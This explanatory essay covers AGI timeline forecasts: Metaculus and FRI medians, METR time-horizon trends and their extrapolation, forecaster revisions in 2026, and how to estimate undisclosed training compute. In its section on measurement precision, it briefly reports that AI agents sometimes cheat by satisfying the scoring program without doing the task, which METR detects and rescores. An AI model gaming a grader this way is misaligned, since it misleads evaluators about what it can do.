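FRI avoids some of this vagueness by specifying both the level of skill and the share of each job. But a footnote to its post describes the event differently, as a commercial system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. The main definition requires less skill, that of a 90th-percentile professional, but the system must exceed it in every occupation. The main definition is fuller and safer to quote with the 2050 median.

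### Why a Metaculus date moved later as AI improved

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI moved later, which is strange given how quickly AI was improving. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the longest tasks the model can complete at a given success rate. As FRI notes, the longest horizon at 80% success was about an hour and a half in April 2026, and on 8 May it rose to 3 hours and 6 minutes when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

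Part of the movement may just be time passing. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is the same chance every month that a system will pass the test, and that the median wait is two years. In August 2025, the median date is August 2027. If no system has passed by July 2026 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the median wait is still two years, so the median date moves eleven months later, to July 2028, even though the forecaster is no more pessimistic.

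On 20 June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was 23 June 2028. By 26 July, it had moved to 23 August 2028. The date moved two months later in about five weeks, so the forecast wait grew by 25 days.

Forecasters may also have lost confidence more generally. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, had moved its dates later. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expected "around 2030". Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays an article in The Guardian, reported a similar account from Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He said that many others had also moved their dates later over the previous year as they noticed how uneven AI's performance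 was.

The median forecast on the harder Metaculus question also moved later. It was April 2030 in a copy of the page that Metaculus published in early 2025, June 2033 in another copy from that year, and April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy stored by Longterm Wiki. But much of that shift may have happened before August 2025, and it had stopped by summer 2026. In June and July 2026, the easier question's median moved two months later, while the harder one's moved about four months earlier, from February 2033 to October 2032. If forecasters had simply been losing faith in AI, both dates should have moved in the same direction.

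That leaves the resolution criteria, which probably account for some of the difference. The easier question requires a single system to pass four tests, including an Atari game from 1984 and a mathematics exam that limits how many past papers can be in the system's training data. The competition its Turing test is based on no longer takes place. AI companies have little reason to spend money on these tests, and improvements in their models' programming or mathematics don't make them more likely to do so. The question can't close until somebody runs the tests and publishes the results, so a forecaster could reasonably think both that AI had become more capable and that the official date would be later than they had expected.

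The October figures fit this explanation. By then the median was 3 September 2027, almost a year earlier than in July, and the middle half of the probability ran from 23 September 2026 to November 2029. Since 23 September had already passed, forecasters were in effect giving a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed but nobody had yet established that it did. Astra had come out three weeks before 23 September. Some of the 25% may come from people who never updated old forecasts, so this evidence is only suggestive.

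Monthly changes call for some caution. According to copies kept by Longterm Wiki, the harder question's date moved from April 2033 to September 2032 between late February and mid-March 2026. It was back at February 2033 in June. A five-month change in either direction seems to be within the ordinary noise. The later fall to November 2030, more than two years in about four months, is well outside it.

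### Who moved in November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report estimating that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping. Within days, several forecasters changed their predicted dates for AGI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to the report, contains the largest documented revision. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors all now think it will probably arrive during 2027, about three years earlier than Lifland's previous median and about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's. The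 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, an important condition because the same post calls for one.

A superhuman AI researcher is not AGI, because it could be bad at law or accounting. The group's closest equivalent to AGI is an AI that can automate all white-collar work, and its members give that a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Less than a year earlier, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate in the opposite direction. The reversal suggests that a single forecaster's date can depend heavily on the latest measurement. It doesn't discredit the new estimate, since a forecaster should respond to evidence.

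Other people changed their forecasts without giving enough detail to measure the change. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a "strong update towards shorter timelines" because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised, but he does not attach a date to that update. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. By "naively", she means that a simple extrapolation would give this result. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, warned of a reasonable chance of disaster within six months. His forecast is about harm rather than the arrival of AGI, and either could happen without the other.

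In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) disagrees with the AI Futures group about 2027. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He has barely changed his mind, and his earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, said that METR's results did not surprise him. He now asks whether other people really needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

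METR has less interest than AI companies in sounding impressive, but its report is a weaker independent check than the reaction to it might suggest. Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it was proprietary, so readers outside the company can't examine the calculation. The forecasters who revised their dates are also not independent of each other. Mother Jones describes a small circle of nonprofits whose members know one another well (Cotra and Christiano are married). When five of them revise their dates after reading the same redacted report, that is closer to one new piece of evidence than to five. The magazine adds that even within this circle, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

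Inc. Russia connects Legg's increase from 50% to 65% with a run of scientific results in the second half of November, especially a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude. Independent technical checks had succeeded by 27 November, but the institute that offers a prize for the problem had not accepted the proof. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that on an earlier FRI question, a quarter of experts had given AI only a 30% chance of solving a problem from the same prize list by 2040, while another quarter had given it 81%.

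OpenAI's 22 November post had no comparable effect on published forecasts. It showed how the perplexity of the company's pretrained models, a measure of how badly they predict unfamiliar text, had improved over time. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI called on other companies to publish the same figures and proposed using them to help control the pace of development. Forecasters who revised their dates that month cited METR's report or the new science, and none is known to have cited the perplexity figures.

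The large groups had not been asked again since METR's November report. FRI's panel, both AI Impacts surveys and the October Metaculus figures all predate it. The biggest recent change in a large group's forecast, the two-year fall in Metaculus' date for general AI, also came before the report.

### Why the groups still disagree

Differing definitions explain only some of the spread. Legg expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind, and the forecasts for the two Metaculus questions are about three years apart. But the AI Futures Project's white-collar AI and FRI's AGI both concern non-physical work at or above the level of strong professionals, and their forecasts still differ widely. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds before 2028, while FRI's median expert gives a 25% chance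 by 2039, and only on the assumption that AGI arrives this century. FRI also requires that costs stay under a limit and that a majority of its panel agree, but it would be surprising if meeting those requirements took two decades.

The survey date matters more for the surveys of researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the December 2024 survey moved it another five years earlier. Those respondents had not seen GPT-5, let alone Astra. FRI's panel is much more recent. Even if its experts' forecasts had since moved as far as the Metaculus crowd's did between June and October 2026, their median would still be about 2048.

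The effect of access to private information is harder to assess. Amodei and Altman can see models that nobody outside their companies has used, and both give early dates, but they also raise money from investors who like early dates. Hassabis and Legg have access to much the same information at Google DeepMind, and their estimates differ by a couple of years, probably in large part because Legg uses a less demanding definition of AGI. Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI but no longer has access to the newest models, estimated a decade. If the private evidence pointed clearly to one year, the people who have seen it would probably agree more closely.

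Forecasters seem to disagree most about how much they can infer from a measured trend about the rest of human work. FRI asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expect about another twenty years to pass between that point and AGI. By contrast, the AI Futures Project expects AI that can do such work to speed up AI research, so that the remaining steps follow quickly.

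Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of progress more than AI experts did, which is a reason to give the trends more weight than the panel does. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues for giving the trends less weight. He cites data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than those in benchmarks and the models manage much shorter ones. He says the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend.

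80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* considers the growth in AI revenue, a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI and the trouble AI still has running a business, among other evidence. Forecasters who think running a business is mostly a longer version of the tasks AI already does will expect that trouble to disappear as AI becomes able to complete longer tasks. If they think it takes skills that benchmarks don't measure, they have little reason to predict that AGI will arrive sooner when a benchmark score rises.

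## Projecting an arrival date from measured progress

Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years usually rely on the steep and fairly regular rate at which AI has been improving. If that continues, AI will soon be able to do very long pieces of work. They most often cite the trend in METR's time horizon. Projecting a date from that trend takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but it is much harder to say whether the AI projected for that date would be AGI.

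### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a few very slow ones than an ordinary average would. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, writing code that processes payments and catches duplicates when they arrive in different currencies and from different time zones. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and the experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

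An AI agent, which is a model with tools and software that let it act over many steps, then makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores them. AI generally succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives a shorter account of it. One way to write the curve is:

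p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

T is the time a human takes to do the task, p is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply p falls as T increases. When T equals H, p is 0.5, so H is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p is 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

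To get a trend, METR plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of them: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a logarithmic scale such points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/d)

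H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew 180-fold. That is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months.

METR fits its line to all the leading models instead of two, and the resulting doubling time depends on the year the line starts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and signs of faster growth since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

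METR also compared different curves and found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. METR rejects a curve that levels off because the data show no slowdown yet, and because tiny differences in early data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. That is a good reason not to fit such a curve, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

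### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of task by combining each model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the benchmarks that models share to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. Like an IQ scale, the index has no natural unit, so five points at the top of the scale need not be the same amount of improvement as five points at the bottom.

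Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and an earlier estimate was about 15. OpenAI uses its own version of the index and finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

No one has shown that AGI begins at a particular ECI score, so forecasters convert the index into time horizons. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. Both rates are close to METR's recent trend, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the five-point rule comes from the same models that METR measured, and a company that trains its models heavily on programming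 will raise both their ECI scores and their time horizons.

### From sixteen hours to a working year

METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 8 May 2026, was a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose that AGI is AI that can do a task that takes a skilled person a working year, about 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow by a factor of 125, which is almost exactly seven doublings. Rearranging the formula gives the wait:

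t = d × log2(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7d

The table's last column repeats the calculation for 80% success, starting from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for the same model. That takes about 9.3 doublings. All the dates are counted from May 2026.

| Doubling time | Basis | One-year tasks at 50% success | One-year tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 1.7 years (January 2028) | 2.3 years (August 2028) |
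| 4 months | Common reading of the recent trend | 2.3 years (September 2028) | 3.1 years (June 2029) |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 2.5 years (November 2028) | 3.3 years (September 2029) |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 3.7 years (February 2030) | 5.0 years (May 2031) |

Most of the spread in projected dates comes from the doubling time. The threshold matters less because task length grows exponentially. At a four-month doubling time, lowering the threshold from a one-year task to a one-month task moves the date only about 14 months earlier.

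The more serious assumption is that a one-year horizon amounts to AGI. METR's tasks are nearly all about software, so the projection doesn't directly cover law, teaching or running a company. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its timings also come from people who are new to the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert who already knows the material may be up to ten times faster. If AGI has to do a year of that expert's work, the required horizon could be ten times longer, which would add about 13 months at a doubling time of four months.

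A one-year horizon could also be more than AGI requires. METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row are still one-hour tasks. Much of what people do in a year consists of shorter jobs, and an AI that could do all of those reliably might count as AGI long before it could complete a year-long project.

The other large assumption is that the doubling time stays the same. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, predicts that it will lengthen in 2026 or 2027, because developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. Even with that slowdown, the essay gives a median of three years to AGI. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the doubling time.

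So far, people who extrapolated the older trend have mostly predicted slower progress than has occurred. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The same calculation would then have put one-year tasks in early 2031, using the seven-month doubling time current at that point. By May 2026, even the slowest row of the table gave a date a year earlier. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's original study, if anything, counted against the most aggressive AGI forecasts. That was a fair reading of a seven-month doubling time, but an 89-day doubling time supports it much less.

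Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Seven weeks later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a new set of measurements that includes tasks far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A week is roughly Cotra's 80th percentile, with a month of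 the year still to go. At that rate, going from 40 hours to a working year takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months, which gives the summer of 2028. That date agrees well with the middle of the table, but the agreement is weak evidence because the figures are second-hand and come from a different set of tasks.

The trend implies an earlier date than 2030, which FRI's median expert gave for AI completing eight-hour software tasks at 80% success. AI was only 2.4 doublings away from such tasks when FRI asked, so even at 196 days per doubling, it would reach them by the summer of 2027. These experts either expected progress to slow sharply almost at once or didn't think the trend was worth extrapolating.

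### How the AI Futures Project gets its date

The AI Futures Project uses horizons to forecast a narrower milestone, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated coder could still be poor at choosing research directions and at everything outside software.

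The forecasters connect horizon to date through effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A new method that gets the same result from half the operations counts as a doubling of effective compute. METR's measurements show roughly how the horizon has grown with effective compute. The forecasters use them to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, and then when a leading company will have that much. This lets them account for changes that a straight-line projection leaves out, such as a slowdown in chip purchases or faster progress once AI does more of the research.

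In the first-quarter update, Daniel Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the three months since their previous forecasts, METR had published its faster doubling times, and the longest horizon it had measured had risen from about five hours to about twelve. In a model anchored on horizons, either change would make the forecast date earlier.

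In its next update, in August, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had become only slightly earlier but that it felt more confident in them. It had added evidence from coding uplift, meaning how much more programming people get done with AI than without it, and from AI companies' revenue. Both help offset a weakness of horizons, which depend on whichever tasks METR happens to have. Customers pay for help with real, messy work, so rising revenue suggests that the improvement isn't confined to tests. But revenue also rises when more people hear about a product, and programmers can be wrong about how much time AI saves them.

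The group revised its forecast in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A company that would rather have AI than its best human researchers could presumably also do without its human programmers, so the revision implies an automated coder by 2027, at least six months earlier than Kokotajlo's median in the spring.

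### How precise the horizons are

Even METR's staff warn against taking individual horizons literally. Lee quotes one of them, David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A January note from METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

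The main cause is a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and the best models now solve some of its hardest ones. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with that set. Cotra adds that people have done fewer of the long tasks, so the lengths of those tasks are more often guesses.

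*How to game the METR plot*, an essay about the earlier task set, counts only 14 tasks in the range that decided the best models' scores. Solving one or two more would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning problems, which companies deliberately train on because they want to sell models that are good at them. The essay argues that METR measures exactly the skills companies work on hardest, so its results may not carry over to other skills, but it doesn't accuse companies of cheating. The January set has more tasks, which makes scores less dependent on any one of them but doesn't solve the problem with the choice of skills.

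Agents sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such attempts and rescores them. A reviewer could defensibly count an attempt as a failure, leave it out, or accept it because it passed the scoring program. With so few long tasks, these choices could give very different horizons for the same model.

METR has also corrected its own work. It removed faulty tasks in January 2026, and in March it fixed a statistical mistake that had affected the estimates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes in December 2025. By October 2026, METR's data file listed it as about 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The model's 50% horizon hardly changed.

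These errors matter less to a forecast of AGI than they seem to. If the true horizon is half the reported one, the date is later by one doubling, or about four months. Errors in the doubling time are a larger danger, because a few recent points can change the slope of the whole trend line. Metavert gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Measured from GPT-4, the low end implies a doubling every 5.6 months and the high end one every 3.6. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, AI would reach one-year tasks in about 39 months at the slower rate and about 25 at the faster.

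### Succeeding half the time

Gary Marcus objects to how these numbers are used more than to their accuracy. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May, the result alarmed many people on Twitter. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart uses a 50% success threshold, and that an AI that fails half the time hasn't solved reliability, which he considers the main weakness of current AI. He also objected that the chart covers only software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly.

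The gap between the two success rates is large. The figures for the first three models below come from Metavert, and those for Mythos come from METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, requiring an 80% success rate delays the projected date without changing the trend. The delay in the first table is about 2.4 doublings, or about nine months at a doubling time of four months. But the two horizons don't always grow at the same rate from one model to the next. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. The 80% horizon then caught up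 when Mythos came out.

Marcus would like to see 95% or 99% reliability. METR hasn't measured the 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The logistic curve allows a rough estimate. If the curve for Mythos kept its shape up to 99%, horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% would imply one of about four minutes at 99%. One-year tasks at that level would then be nearly 15 doublings away, or about five years at four months each. Requiring 99% reliability would therefore move the date from 2028 to about 2031, provided that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the others, which is unknown.

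Marcus is also right that METR's tasks still left plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success, even after Mythos had "broken" the chart at 50%. The 80% horizon is therefore the better one to extrapolate for now.

His older argument, made with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, is that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. They praise the care that went into the tasks, but argue that what takes a person a long time isn't always hard for a computer, and that AI has failed at things people find trivial, such as counting the letters in a word. The objection applies most strongly to claims about all cognitive work. Within software, human time predicts fairly well which tasks a model will fail, which is all the logistic curve requires.

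### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. Each comes with full instructions and a result that a program can check. Lee points out that in real workplaces, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the work was good.

This is Witkin's main criticism in *Against the METR graph*. METR's original paper acknowledged that its tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, rarely limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. It also rated each task for messiness, and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He also objects that the human timings came from a small and unrepresentative group. The 30% figure dates from early 2025, before GPT-5, so it isn't evidence about what models can do now. But METR later found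 that scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of letting a program check it.

The November measurements include some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This weakness is roughly what one would expect, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success, which is available for code and mathematics but not for choosing a research direction.

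AI may do poorly at messy work now and still be improving at it quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in software and in fields including self-driving and operating a computer, though they started from very different levels. If judgement follows the same pattern, a low starting point adds only a few doublings to the forecast.

Naam's figures from inside AI companies suggest how low the starting point may be. He estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and tasks of nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, the gap alone would delay the projected date by about 20 months. If growth is also slower, as he argues,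 the delay would be longer the more progress is still needed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. As a rough check, a logistic curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16.

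OpenAI's data seem to support both sides, depending on which success rate is used to measure progress. Agents are quickly getting better at completing long tasks some of the time, but there is little sign that they are becoming dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks each month, success rates would understate the progress, and the 80% horizon on a fixed set of tasks might have grown considerably.

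The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Writing serving code is programming, which is most of what METR's tasks measure, and a company can check the code by running it. A lack of clear answers therefore can't fully explain the low success rate.

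## Estimating a training run that its developer does not describe

A trend line shows how fast AI has improved but not why, so a forecaster who extends it has to assume that whatever caused the improvement will continue. To check that assumption, the forecaster needs to know how developers trained the models on the line, and developers used to publish much of this. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training data and its training compute. The technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, left out all three, along with the model's design, the hardware, and how OpenAI had built the dataset and trained the model. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons.

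Many other developers now disclose just as little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, rates companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because its organisers had revised the questions and added companies, but the size of a training run was still harder to find out than in 2020.

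### Why the cause of progress matters

Forecasters want to know how much progress comes from larger training runs, better algorithms, more or better data, and post-training, because each source can run out at a different time. Larger runs need money, chips and electricity. Human writing is finite, so developers will eventually have to manufacture data. Post-training grew very quickly from a small base, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes researchers at Epoch AI who thought in 2025 that it probably couldn't keep growing that fast for much more than a year. Nobody knows when better algorithms will run out, and AI may find some of them itself.

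A forecast can change a lot depending on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from larger training runs and how much from more efficient algorithms. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. Training runs might be growing fourfold a year while algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient, or runs might only be doubling while algorithms improve fivefold. If a chip shortage then limited the growth of runs to 1.5 times a year, and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the next tenfold gain would take 21 months in the first case and about 14 in the second.

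### Counting operations from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models and fills in missing compute figures in three main ways. The most direct uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the number of tokens, the word fragments it trains on:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token.

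Microsoft's in-house AI division still publishes enough to try this. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it pretrained MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-made data. Notes by Glenn Lockwood add two later stages, of 3.4 trillion and 150 billion tokens, and give the model 35 billion active parameters. "Active" matters here. The model contains many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token to only 8 of 512 of them, so the other parameters do no work on that token. The estimate is:

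6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3.355 × 10^13) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

An estimate of training compute can be far too high if it uses a model's total parameters instead of its active ones. Microsoft's next model, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 80 billion are active, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Using the total would make the estimate 35 times too high.

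When a developer hides N and D, the hardware may still give the run away:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical computing capacity that goes into useful training. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

OpenAI has never confirmed how it trained GPT-4. Transformer reports that leaked data, analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, suggest about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and SemiAnalysis put utilization at 32–36%. Taking the middle of each range gives:

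25,000 × (95 × 86,400) × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The table shows how the estimate changes if the leak is somewhat wrong. Its ranges for chips and utilization are wider than the reported ones to allow for rounding and guesswork.

| Input varied | Low value | High value | Estimate (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 90 | 100 | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Chips | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
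| Utilization | 25% | 45% | 1.6 to 2.9 |
| All three together | | | 1.2 to 3.6 |

Even if every input is wrong in the same direction, the highest estimate is only three times the lowest. Epoch found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, so a threefold range equals eight to ten months of growth, which is tolerable in a forecast that runs to 2030 or 2050.

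The larger risk is that the leak itself is false. SemiAnalysis also reported about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, for which 6ND gives the same 2.2 × 10^25. This agreement shows only that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another, which they would also be if somebody had calculated some of them from the rest.

Epoch's remaining method is for models about which even less is known. Researchers plot benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then read off how much a model with a given score would typically have needed. This works only if developers get similar results from similar amounts of compute, and the differences between them can be very large. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that the company, a small developer, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model (the model after pretraining but before post-training) with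 about a fiftieth of the operations, which is around half of what GPT-3 took. Magic is assessing its own method, but if the claim is even roughly right, an estimate of its compute based on its scores would have been too high by a factor of about 50, compared with an error of a factor of three for the hardware calculation.

Post-training makes the problem worse, because it can raise a score a great deal for very little computation. The clearest example is GPT-5.

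### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Each major GPT model up to GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times more compute to train than the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue that trend. But Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, a very large model released six months earlier that many people found disappointing.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains the drop in compute by cost. OpenAI spent something like $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With newer post-training techniques, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could perform as well. That cuts the cost of training about tenfold, but not necessarily the cost of development, because OpenAI also had to run many experiments to find the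 techniques.

As Epoch AI acknowledges, this doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, or train the smaller model for longer. Limited chips and time were probably much of the reason. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. At GPT-4's utilization, such a run would take nearly six months on 200,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers and run experiments, and it was under pressure to release something better that summer.

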